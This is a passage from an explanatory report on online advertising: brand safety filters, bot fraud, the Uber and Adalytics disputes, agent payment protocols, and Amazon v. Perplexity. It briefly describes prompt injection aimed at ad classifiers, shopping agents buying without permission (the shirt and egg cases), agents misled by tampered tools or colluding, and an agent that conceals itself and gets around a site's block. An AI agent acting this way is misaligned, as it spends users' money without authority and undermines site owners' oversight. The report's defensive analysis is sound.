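Only the last is plainly a classification error, though the third shows a gap in coverage that many advertisers may not know about. Adalytics repeatedly acknowledges that the tags may only measure advertisements, not filter them, so its screenshots show that verified advertisements reached harmful pages, but not how often a filter fails when it is switched on. Finding that rate would take a random sample of pages from campaigns with known settings, graded by people who don't work for either company. The buyers' reports that marked every impression safe are better evidence of misjudged pages than the tags are, because a safe rating records a judgement, which a tag may not do.

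Both companies have something to gain from the dispute. DoubleVerify sells the filters and Adalytics sells a competing way to check where advertisements run.

Adalytics and DoubleVerify are also in court over a different report, Adalytics's March 2025 findings on advertisements served to bots. DoubleVerify sued for defamation in Maryland, ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025) reported that May. DoubleVerify argues that the report ignored the checks the company makes after an advertisement has run, and so implied that customers routinely pay for advertisements served to bots. It also alleges that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as showing its customers' advertisements had no apparent connection to DoubleVerify, according to the law blog post *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). Adalytics calls the suit an attempt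 by a large corporation to shut down protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the case go ahead, including the defamation and false advertising claims. He dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, but DoubleVerify may revise and refile it. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* explains that the court had to accept DoubleVerify's factual allegations as true at this stage. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the bot report was false and has no direct bearing on the image host.

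### Blocked news and approved junk

Filters also wrongly keep advertisements off legitimate journalism. The crudest filters reject any page that contains a listed word, such as "shooting" or "abuse". A report on a child abuse trial may contain more of those words than a page that hosts child abuse material. In the spring of 2020, many advertisers blocked the word "coronavirus", and newspapers lost advertising on the stories that most people were reading.

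Suppose a newspaper sells three million impressions a month at $6 per thousand, for $18,000. Filters reject the 40% that appear beside stories about war, crime and disease, and the paper can sell those slots only to less careful buyers, at $1 per thousand. Its income falls to $12,000. It could recover some of the money by replacing some of those stories with ones the filters accept, such as recipes.

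An advertiser loses little when its filter rejects a harmless page, because the web offers plenty of other slots. Advertisers are therefore likely to choose stricter filters than they would if they also had to bear the publishers' losses. In the earlier table, going from the first filter to the second avoids 40,000 harmful placements and rejects 40 million more harmless ones. At $3 per thousand, publishers lose about $3 in sales for each harmful placement avoided. Going from the second filter to the third raises that loss to about $50, though publishers would recover part of their losses by selling the slots to other advertisers. A $50 loss seems well worth accepting to avoid a placement beside child abuse material, but it is much harder to justify for keeping a shoe advertisement away from an election report.

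The danger to the brand may be smaller than advertisers fear. In 2024, the marketing group Stagwell surveyed almost 50,000 American adults and found that advertisements did about as well beside stories on politics, crime and war as beside sport or entertainment. Stagwell was campaigning for more advertising in news at the time, and it asked people what they would buy instead of tracking what they bought. But the survey is at least a reason to expect advertisers to provide evidence that ordinary hard news hurts them.

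Pages with almost no value to a reader can pass every test. A brand safety filter won't block a machine-written recipe page, because the page contains no violence, sex or politics. If its owner fills it with large advertisements that stay on the screen, it also scores well on *viewability*, the share of advertisements that had a chance to be seen. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, estimated in 2023 that sites made mainly to carry advertising took 21% of the impressions and 15% of the spending in its sample. It noted that such sites tend to do well on the industry's usual measures. Many of them employed human writers, so the figures aren't an estimate for machine-made pages, but a language model makes such sites much cheaper to run.

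In the same year NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found advertisements for 141 major brands on unreliable AI-generated news sites. The buying systems had therefore accepted such sites, but the finding doesn't show how a brand safety filter rated them. By July 2025 DoubleVerify was publishing advice about the risks of AI-generated recipe sites. Better detection of harm won't solve this problem, because the pages are harmless. The advertiser has to score quality separately, and may have to accept a higher price per click.

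### Language models as readers and buyers

A language model can fix some of these errors. Unlike a keyword list, it can usually tell a news report about abuse from abuse itself. Cheaper models also make it worthwhile to analyse less popular pages. If the cost of analysing a page fell from one cent to a tenth of a cent, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from 100 advertisements to 10.

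Before the image-host case became public, DoubleVerify had described its classifier as "AI-powered" and able to analyse images, according to Adalytics, so even a capable classifier is little help with pages it never analyses. A page's owner can also earn advertising money through prompt injection, for example by planting a note that an editor has approved the page for all advertisers.

Language-model agents have also begun to plan and buy campaigns. In October 2025, a group of advertising companies that included Yahoo and PubMatic released the Ad Context Protocol, a common format that buyers' agents can use to ask sellers for ad space. A firm can give such an agent an instruction that no standard category covers, such as avoiding image hosts that allow anonymous uploads. But a language model is generally too slow to bid in auctions that give bidders a tenth of a second. It is better suited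 to choosing among packages of ad space and leaving the individual bids to ordinary software. When it does this, it relies on the seller's description of the package and on the same stored page ratings as before.

Companies that grade advertisements are also helping to buy them. DoubleVerify owns Scibids, whose AI adjusts advertisers' bids, and Rijo reports that DoubleVerify credits wider use of Scibids for part of its growth in the third quarter of 2026. Combining the services could work well, since the bidding software could use the page ratings directly, but the same company may then help choose a placement and report on whether it was safe.

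An agent can learn to avoid harmful pages only if somebody tells it where its advertisements ran. When the senators wrote their letters in 2025, Amazon's automated campaign product, Performance+, reported the site where an advertisement ran, but not the page. One buyer told AdExchanger that getting such information about Google's Performance Max was a major hassle. An agent that had only site-level information about the image host would have seen cheap clicks, a site name and a rating of 100% safe, and would have had good reason to buy more.

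## Advertising fraud: paying for views by bots

Cheap clicks may not come from people. The owner of a site can run software that opens the site's pages, loads the advertisements and clicks on some of them. The advertiser then pays for views and clicks that didn't come from potential customers.

The industry calls such activity *invalid traffic*. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines it as activity that falls short of certain quality criteria or otherwise doesn't belong in an audience count. There are two grades:

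- *General invalid traffic* is what a firm can find by routine means, such as checking visitors against a list. It includes search-engine crawlers, known bot traffic from data centres, and advertisements one pixel in size.
- *Sophisticated invalid traffic* takes advanced analysis to find. It includes bots that imitate people, devices that malware has taken over, workers paid to click, and sites that pose as other sites.

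The grades describe how hard the traffic is to detect, whatever its purpose. When a search engine's crawler loads an advertisement, the view is invalid even though the crawler isn't meant to cheat anyone. The Media Rating Council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that measurers often can't establish, according to its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025).

The machine-written recipe sites that pass brand safety filters are a different problem from bot traffic. Their visitors are real people, so a bot filter has no basis for rejecting them, but they are worth little to the buyer. The advertising company DecryptAds found more than 2,100 such sites with invented authors, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*.

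In a false claim of credit, the customer and the sale are real, but someone falsely claims that an advertisement caused the sale. The council's standard counts some of these claims as sophisticated invalid traffic, but checking whether the buyer is human won't detect them.

### How a budget moves towards bots

Suppose a shoe shop buys ad space on two sites. The honest site brings 2 clicks for $5 and an occasional sale, while the bot site brings 20 clicks for $1 and no sales. An ad-buying system scored on cost per click chooses the bot site, because a click there costs $0.05 instead of $2.50.

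The table shows how the system spends a budget of $100 a day, assuming that one honest click in 20 leads to a sale. The system splits the money evenly on the first day, then divides it in proportion to the clicks each dollar bought.

| | Honest site | Bot site | Clicks | Cost per click | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot site appears | $100 | $0 | 40 | $2.50 | 2 |
| First day with both | $50 | $50 | 1,020 | $0.10 | 1 |
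| Next day | $2 | $98 | 1,961 | $0.05 | 0.04 |

The system now does 50 times better by its own score, but the shop's sales have fallen from two a day to one every 25 days.

The obvious fix is to score the system on sales, but sales are rare, so the system learns from them slowly. Many advertisers therefore score it on an earlier step, such as signing up for an account. A bot can fill in a form almost as easily as it can click, so the advertiser collects accounts that never lead to a sale.

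A completed payment is much harder to forge than a view, so fraudsters claim credit for real sales instead. Advertisers commonly credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Suppose a shop would sell 100 pairs of shoes a day without advertising. A dishonest network plants false clicks on the phones of many people in the area, including 30 of those customers, and the shop credits it with 30 sales. Because the network caused none of them, its costs are tiny and it can charge $2 a sale. An honest network that persuades people to buy might need to charge $5. The system again chooses the dishonest network because it is cheaper, even though every sale it counts is real.

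### Uber switches off its advertising

Uber's experience in 2017 is the best-known example. Kevin Frisch, who ran its performance marketing, later said in a podcast that the company turned off $100 million of its $150 million annual ad spending and saw basically no change in rider installs. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* retells his account, and *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, a post on the personal blog indi.ca, puts the eventual cut at $120 million. Installs attributed to ads fell, and installs by people who found the app themselves rose by almost exactly as much, according to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing*.

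Uber had tried to protect itself by paying only when a real rider took a trip and paid for it. According to Frisch in Wytlabs' *How Uber’s advertising team combated ad fraud amid period of protest*, networks got around this by generating clicks on thousands of devices and waiting for some of the owners to install Uber on their own. In a more targeted scheme, some "battery saver" apps detected when a person typed "Uber" into the Google Play store and generated a click at that moment, according to Input's *Uber burned through $100 million thanks to digital ad fraud*.

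Uber sued its advertising agency, Fetch, in 2017, starting years of litigation. It then dropped the federal case and said it would pursue related claims in state court. Fetch sued Uber for more than $19.7 million in unpaid invoices, The Express Tribune reported. Uber also accused Phunware, one of the networks Fetch had hired, of a scheme that cost Uber $17 million, according to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*.

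That case never went to trial because Phunware had destroyed some of the evidence, including a whistleblower's files and logs of where Uber's advertisements had run, according to Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021). The court dismissed Phunware's own claims and entered a default judgment for Uber. Phunware then agreed to pay $6 million in late 2020, according to CHEQ's *10 Crucial Lessons from the $6m Uber Ad fraud settlement*. Uber saved far more money by stopping the advertising than it recovered from Phunware.

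The figures come from Frisch and from a company that was seeking damages. Even if they are accurate, they show only that the advertisements caused few installs. Fraud would explain that, but so would legitimate advertisements shown to people who were about to install Uber anyway.

### Advertisements served to bots that said they were bots

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published by Adalytics in March 2025, claims that advertisements also reached bots that openly identified themselves. This is more surprising than a failure to catch sophisticated fraud, which is hard to detect. Adalytics used records from three bots that had crawled more than two million websites over seven years. None was built to commit fraud. The HTTP Archive bot studies how web pages work and identifies itself as a bot. URLScan.io's bot looks for dangerous sites and doesn't identify itself by default. Adalytics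 didn't name the operator of the third bot.

Every visit in these records came from a bot, so any "human" label was a mistake. Adalytics found that Integral Ad Science's tool for publishers gave that label 17% of the time to bots that identified themselves as bots, although the industry's list of known bots had included them since 2013. The tool labelled undeclared bots as human 77% of the time. AdExchanger reported that one unnamed publisher's own analysis found that DoubleVerify's publisher tool labelled URLScan's bot as human 21% of the time.

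The bots received advertisements for thousands of brands, and for the US Navy and healthcare.gov. Code in some of the advertisements, including the Navy's, referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. In a few cases Integral Ad Science's tool correctly identified a bot, but it still received an advertisement, perhaps because another company in the chain ignored the warning.

The vendors mainly replied that serving an advertisement doesn't necessarily mean charging for it. DoubleVerify (2025) said it removes general invalid traffic from the billable count afterwards, and had detected the bot in every example for which it still held full data. It also said that over 90% of the examples came from URLScan, so a report about "declared" bots relied mostly on one that doesn't identify itself as a bot. Google told AdExchanger that it sometimes serves an advertisement to a suspected bot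 on purpose, to avoid alerting the operator. The Media Rating Council objected that Adalytics had looked only at filtering before the bid, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*.

The reply about URLScan is fair, but it doesn't explain the 17%, which concerns bots that declared themselves. Adalytics' position on billing is less clear. Its report begins with log files and invoices that "suggested" advertisers had paid for views by declared bots. In the defamation suit that followed, however, Adalytics argued that the report never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific ads served to bots, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*. The report also includes a disclaimer that it doesn't estimate the scale of the problem. It is good evidence that filters applied before the bid missed easy bots, but it is of little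 use for estimating how much money advertisers lost.

A refund doesn't undo all of the damage either. If the shoe shop gets back the $98 a day it spent on the bot site, it has still missed the nearly two sales a day that the money would have brought in on the honest site. An ad-buying system that learned from the false clicks may also keep buying them unless somebody removes those clicks from its data.

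### How much traffic is invalid

The most recent rates come from DoubleVerify, which sells protection against the ad fraud it measures. In North America, it found fraud or sophisticated invalid traffic in 0.9% of advertising on desktop, 0.8% in mobile apps and 0.5% on the mobile web, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA*. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the rates were 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively.

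The same company found that AI bots made 15% of the clicks in campaigns without protection. This may be consistent with rates under 1%, because bots can click far more often than people. If people click on one advertisement in 1,000 and bots on one in 50, bots that account for 0.9% of views produce about 15% of clicks. A system scored on clicks is therefore much more exposed to bots than one scored on views.

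DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026) reports fraud rates for streaming television of less than 1% in campaigns that used the company's controls and nearly 9% in campaigns that didn't. Buying directly from a chosen seller did not always prevent fraud. In one healthcare company's direct deal, bots received 34% of the views. Fraud costs about $1.8 million per billion unprotected views, according to the study.

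A bot filter can't count the bots it misses. The gap between protected and unprotected campaigns is good evidence that the filter removes some bots, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how many remain.

Publishers see far more bots than these figures show. The Arena Group, which runs sites such as Parade, told Adalytics that bots usually made 25–30% of its page visits and sometimes over 40%. Those percentages are of all visits, including those by declared bots, which the company blocks before they receive any advertisements.

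### What each check can catch

A bot site may pose as a well-known newspaper so that it can charge a newspaper's prices for ads. The first defence against this is a pair of public lists designed by the IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body.

A publisher puts a file called *ads.txt* on its site, listing every company allowed to sell its ad space and the account number each one uses. When an exchange offers that space, the buyer's software looks up the publisher's file and doesn't bid if the seller's account isn't there. The exchange publishes a second file, *sellers.json*, which names the owner of each account, so the buyer can find out who gets the money. In 2017, the year ads.txt appeared, the Financial Times found exchanges offering space in its name that it had never put up for sale, worth an estimated £1 million a month. The two files make this kind of impersonation much harder, but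 they don't show whether a site's visitors are human, so a bot site trading under its own name can still publish an accurate ads.txt file.

The next step is to check the visitor before the bid. A browser sends its name, called the *user agent*, with every request, along with its network address. Software can compare both with lists of known bots and data centres, then look for subtler signs of automation. The IAB Tech Lab recommends that exchanges and bidders both do this, as Adalytics notes, but an exchange doesn't have to pass on the user agent. AdExchanger's sources suspected that some filters blocked sites with a bad record instead of examining individual visitors. Such a filter would miss a bot that visits a respectable newspaper's site.

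Measurement firms have more data after an advertisement loads, because code on the page can observe the visit and the firm has time to compare it with others. The Media Rating Council's standard requires firms to remove known general invalid traffic from the counts that advertisers pay on, and strongly encourages them to look for sophisticated invalid traffic but doesn't require it. When DoubleVerify finds malicious traffic, it notifies its customers, who then have to ask the publisher for their money back, according to *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*. An official of the council told AdExchanger that vendors disagree more about sophisticated traffic than about general traffic because it requires judgement.

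None of these checks asks whether the advertising caused any sales. To learn that, the advertiser has to switch it off for some people and compare. The shoe shop could pick half of its towns at random, stop advertising there for a month, and count all sales in both halves, ignoring which advertisement claimed the credit. If the two halves are otherwise alike,

Cost per extra sale = spending ÷ (sales with advertising − sales without)

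Suppose the shop spends $1,500 on advertisements and its records attribute 300 sales to them, or $5 per sale. The towns with advertising buy 1,030 pairs, and the towns without it buy 1,000. The advertisements therefore caused about 30 sales, at a cost of $50 per sale.

This check is the hardest to forge because its result depends on money reaching the shop. False clicks and stolen credit change who appears to have caused a sale but don't increase total sales. To fake an effect, a dishonest network would have to buy shoes in the right towns, which would cost it more than it earned. The check loses this protection if the shop counts something cheap to fake, such as sign-ups or app installs, or if it counts orders before returns and disputed card payments come in. The shop should also choose the towns itself, since a network could pick places where sales were already rising.

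Uber's switch-off was cruder because it mostly compared installs before and after the cut. A fast-growing company might have gained installs that month anyway, which could have hidden a real loss. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, describes more careful tests that eBay ran in 2012. When eBay stopped paying for search advertisements on its own name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked them came through the ordinary search results instead. No fraud was involved, since people who typed "eBay" were already trying to reach the site.

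Small advertisers can't easily run these tests. With about 1,000 sales in each half, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 45, so the shop's 30 extra sales could be luck. The shop would need roughly 9,000 sales in each half to distinguish a 3% effect from chance, and more if its towns differ a lot. A month-long test also misses people who see an advertisement now and buy next year.

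### When the visitor is a shopping agent

All the checks on visitors treat a visit by software as worthless to the advertiser, but a shopping agent that browses like a bot may also buy something. DoubleVerify (2025) reported that general invalid traffic rose 86% in the second half of 2024 from a year earlier, and linked 16% of that traffic to legitimate AI tools, including the crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Most of these tools were probably collecting text, not shopping.

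It would be a mistake for advertisers to pay for agents' views in the same way as people's. A person might open 10 pages to choose a lamp, while an agent opens 100. With five advertisements on each page at $3 per thousand views, advertisers would pay 15 cents for the person's views and $1.50 for the agent's, even though there is only one buyer in each case. Agents might not take in the advertisements at all, but those that Nitu and colleagues tested on a news site did click on some.

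Treating every agent's click as fraud is wrong too, because the click can lead to a real order. The Media Rating Council already encourages firms to report separately the declared bots that a publisher has permitted, and firms could report shopping agents the same way. Advertisers could then set a price for agents' visits or refuse to pay for them. But any bot can put a shopping agent's name in its user-agent string, and bot operators will have a reason to do so once agents' visits earn money.

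Paying only for completed sales removes most of that incentive, but a connector's operator can still claim credit for sales it didn't cause. It can attach its commission link to a product the agent would have chosen anyway, just as Uber's ad networks attached their clicks to riders who were already installing the app. A shop could test for this by suspending commissions in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its total sales fall.

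## Proving what the user authorised

Any bot can borrow a shopping agent's name, so a shop needs better evidence before it accepts an order from software. Google, Visa, Mastercard and others have published protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages, that supply some of this evidence. A payment check may answer up to four questions:

- *Identity*: is the agent the one it claims to be?
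- *Permission to pay*: did this user allow it to spend money?
- *Match*: does this purchase fall within what the user allowed?
- *Preference*: is it what the user wanted?

Suppose a man lets his agent spend up to $70 on a desk lamp. If a thief's software poses as his agent, the identity check should fail. If his real agent buys a $66 kettle, it has permission to pay, but he didn't authorise that purchase. If it buys a $66 lamp that is too dim to read by, the purchase is authorised but isn't what he wanted. No payment protocol can catch that, because he never told anyone how bright the lamp should be.

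### Signatures and tokens

A *digital signature* is a number that a device calculates from a document and a secret number, the *private key*. Anyone can check the signature with the matching *public key*, but they can't use that key to make new signatures.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, shows how this works. Software first reduces the document to a short number called a *hash*, which changes if anybody edits the text. Say the hash of an order for a $66 lamp is 4. The customer's phone holds the private key, 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The phone calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The shop calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the price to $96, the hash becomes, say, 5, and no longer matches. With numbers this small anyone could work out the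 private key, so real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key to sign exactly this document, but not that the key's owner read the document or was holding the phone.

To make a payment token, the card network issues a substitute number and keeps the link to the real card in its own records. It can restrict the substitute to one agent, one shop or one amount, which limits what a thief who copies it can spend. An *access token* instead lets an app use somebody's account, for example to place orders, and it may stay valid for weeks.

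### One purchase through Google's protocol

Google released the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 companies. Suppose a woman wants running shoes for less than $70, and her agent, the shop and her bank all follow the first published specification.

1. Her agent turns the request into an *Intent Mandate*. This repeats the request in ordinary words, lists any shops or products she has specified, and gives an expiry time. She reads it, and her phone signs it.
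2. The shop's software puts together a basket with the shoes at $62, delivery at $4, her address and the return terms. The shop signs this *Cart Mandate*, which commits it to sell on those terms for a limited time.
3. Her digital wallet supplies a payment token for the card she wants to use.
4. Her phone shows her the basket and the card on a screen that the agent can't alter. She approves with a fingerprint. The phone then signs the hashes of the basket and the payment details together, so nobody can attach her approval to a different basket.
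5. The card network and her bank receive a *Payment Mandate* along with the ordinary payment request. It tells the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her for more proof.

If a dispute follows, the companies can compare these records with one another and with what arrived.

| Complaint | What to compare | What the records show |
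|---|---|---|
| "I never agreed to $66" | Her signature and the basket | Somebody approved $66 on her phone |
| The shop sent the wrong size | The basket and the delivery | The shop broke the terms it signed |
| The agent bought final-sale shoes, though she had asked for returnable ones | The Intent Mandate and the basket | The purchase went beyond what she allowed |
| The shoes pinch | Nothing relevant | The records can't help |

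The third complaint could arise if she let the agent buy while she was away. AP2 allows this by having her sign the Intent Mandate in advance and skip the approval in step 4, though a shop that is unsure of her wishes can insist on asking her. The match then depends on how precisely the Intent Mandate describes what she allowed. The first published format had separate fields for permitted shops, products and refundability, but a price limit had to be written into the description in ordinary words. A simple program can compare two product codes but can't reliably tell whether "under $70" includes delivery, so a person or another language model has to interpret the phrase.

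### Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, deals mainly with identity. An approved agent signs each request it sends to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in Visa's directory. The signature covers the site and page, whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a one-time number that stops anyone from reusing the signature. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer. The signature doesn't cover the user's instructions, so a shop could confirm that an agent is genuine and still sell it something its user had ruled out.

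Under Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers an agent before it can pay, then issues a payment token that ties the card to that agent and to the user's consent. On its own, Agent Pay provides better evidence that an agent was allowed to use a card than of what it was allowed to buy. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, an open format for a signed record that links a user's instructions to the resulting purchase.

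OpenAI and Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to run Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. The shop receives the order through the protocol, decides whether to accept it and handles delivery and returns itself. The user approves the purchase in the chat app, and the payment token specifies the shop, a maximum amount and an expiry time. A program can easily enforce these limits. But the user signs nothing, so the evidence of approval is mostly the platform's own record.

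| | Identity | Permission to pay | Match | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Partly, through lists of trusted companies | Yes, with the user's signature | Yes for an approved basket, less surely when the user is away | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Agent Pay | Yes | Yes, through the token | Partly, more with Verifiable Intent | No |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Partly, the shop recognises the platform | Partly, on the platform's word | Amount and shop only | No |

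A shop could combine them, for example by using Visa's signature to recognise an agent and AP2's records to check its basket.

By 2026, none of them was a finished standard with a long record of disputes. OpenAI closed Instant Checkout, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's first product, in March of that year. AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation early in the year, according to *SoK*, a review of security in agent payments (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

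### The shirt

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The user challenges the charge. The shop's records show an order through the user's account, the payment service's records show the charge, and the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy. All three sets of records can be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to that task.

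The order could go through because the user had connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the access token from that day still worked. The shop couldn't see the new instruction, which stayed with the agent company. The agent was able to buy but didn't have permission, as when Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler.

Luitel proposes turning each instruction into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or pass spending power to another agent. The user approves the limits and the agent company signs them, together with the identity of the agent and the user's account. Every request the agent makes for this task includes a random reference number. At checkout the shop uses this number to look up the limits, finds that buying isn't allowed and refuses the order. Each company keeps its part of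 the record in a form that shows if anyone changes it later, and the user gets a plain receipt showing that the agent tried to buy and the shop blocked it.

The reference number reduces privacy because it lets companies connect a person's activity across several services. Luitel therefore proposes making it short-lived and hiding it from companies not involved in the task.

AP2 could stop the purchase too, but only if the shop requires a signed mandate. The user never signed one for a shirt, so the shop would reject the agent's order. A shop that also accepts ordinary orders on a saved card might never notice that an agent placed this one. Even if every agent checkout ran these checks, they would do little good while agents could still use the checkouts meant for people.

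A signed record can hurt the user. If the agent misreads the instruction and writes a mandate to buy a shirt for up to $30, and the user taps "approve" without reading it, the shop and the bank have good evidence that the user authorised the purchase. Luitel proposes that the agent company keep the user's original words alongside the approved limits, so that an investigator could spot the mistake. That helps only if the company still has the words and hands them over, even though they would show that its own agent was at fault. Tamper-evident storage can show that a record was edited, but it can't bring back the original words if the company has deleted them.

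Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how a user can retrieve it. If the shop, the payment service and the agent company could each produce their records in 90% of disputes, independently of one another, all three sets would be available in only 73% of disputes. Even a complete set wouldn't get the $30 back, because AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss.

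American lawmakers and standards officials have started on parts of this. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. The bill wouldn't expressly require records that link up across companies, which the shirt case needs. NIST's February 2026 draft paper on agent identity starts with agents that work inside a single organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

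### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

An attacker can cause a purchase even when the evidence is complete and every signature is valid. Mao and colleagues drew on 142 papers, protocol documents, industry reports and accounts of incidents to find where this can happen. They compared eight protocols and interfaces on five kinds of protection: keeping the agent's decisions free from tampering, authorising payments, establishing trust between agents, preventing market manipulation and complying with the law. None covered all five, and six, including AP2, have no measures to protect the agent's decisions.

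The paper describes 12 ways in which a weakness in one part of the system can cause harm in another. Two of them look alike to the user but need different remedies. In one, a tool that the agent relies on changes the payment details after the agent has chosen well. In the other, the tool gives the agent false information before it chooses. Suppose the man's agent picks a good $66 lamp and a tool swaps in another seller's account. If he has signed the basket and the payee together, the new account won't match what he signed, and the payment stops. But if a price-comparison tool falsely lists every rival lamp at $120, the agent picks the attacker's lamp and the man approves it. Everyone then signs an accurate record of the purchase, so the signatures don't reveal that the choice was based on false prices.

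Mao and colleagues therefore propose five layers of defence:

1. Clean up outside text and check where a tool comes from before the agent uses it.
2. Before each action, have separate software check that it fits the current task and seller.
3. Keep the payment credentials away from the language model, and enforce narrow spending rules where the payment gets its signature.
4. Make agents prove their identity to one another, and watch for groups of agents that collude or pose as many independent ones.
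5. Monitor totals over days and weeks, with records that reveal tampering and an automatic stop when losses or exposure build up.

Most of the payment protocols work in the third layer. The first two layers would have a better chance of catching the false prices. The fifth layer is for harm that can build up from payments that each look fine. For example, a thousand agents could act on the same false tip, each within its permission.

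Requiring several agents to sign each payment may add little if they all run on the same model, Mao and colleagues warn.

The design is sensible, but it remains a proposal, and nobody has shown how much fraud the five layers would stop together. The paper concentrates on cryptocurrency and payments between programs, and mostly excludes ordinary card payments. It leaves out Visa's and Mastercard's protocols, and the "ACP" it compares is not the one by OpenAI and Stripe. It also describes AP2 as a research proposal in which agents negotiate over "payment intents", which only loosely matches Google's mandates. These details affect the scores for individual protocols but not the argument for using several layers.

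### Amazon v. Perplexity

Payment protocols assume that agents will identify themselves. Perplexity decided that the agent in its Comet browser would not, and Amazon sued.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed to use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to give its assistant a distinctive user-agent string, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to get around it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against entering computer systems without authorisation, and a similar Californian law.

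Amazon argues that an outside company that shops for people should do so openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson compared this to the relationship between food delivery apps and the restaurants they order from (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also told the appeals court that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026).

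Perplexity responds that the customer is the one shopping. It likened the assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. It also said that users' login details stay on their own devices, and that Amazon would rather show people advertisements than make shopping easier. In its appeal, covered by PPC Land (2026), it warned that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users had chosen.

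Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells advertising in its store and runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so an outside agent that ignores sponsored listings could cost it both advertising revenue and Rufus users. But a shop also has a legitimate reason to want to know when software is placing an order, since its fraud checks depend on it. An agent that identifies itself to Amazon can lose access, which creates an incentive to hide. Signatures like Visa's would stop impostors but would not remove that incentive. Removing it would take some rule on when a shop may turn away an agent its customer has sent.

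The courts have so far ruled on a narrower question, whether Perplexity's agent may enter customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that the agent entered the accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put her order on hold, then cancelled it on 4 August.

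The appeals court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The judges also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they limited their decision to the facts before them. They did not hold that agents have a right to conceal themselves or that shops must let them in. In September the court left its decision in place after Amazon asked for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

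Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, with a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the store's conditions of use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself either. Meta, which had refused to remove Amazon from the service, says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

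In the latest ruling, at the start of December, a federal judge in California dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The mobile version could matter a great deal because the August decision depended on how Comet worked. If the assistant on a phone reaches Amazon through Perplexity's own servers, the court's reason for treating the user as the one who entered may no longer apply.

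## Spending limits, supervision and who bears the loss

Whatever the courts decide about agents' access to shops, an agent that gets in can still waste its user's money. Users and firms can limit the losses with controls set in advance. Law and contracts determine who pays for the mistakes those controls don't prevent.

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit enforced outside the model | Large or repeated overspending | Bad purchases below the limit |
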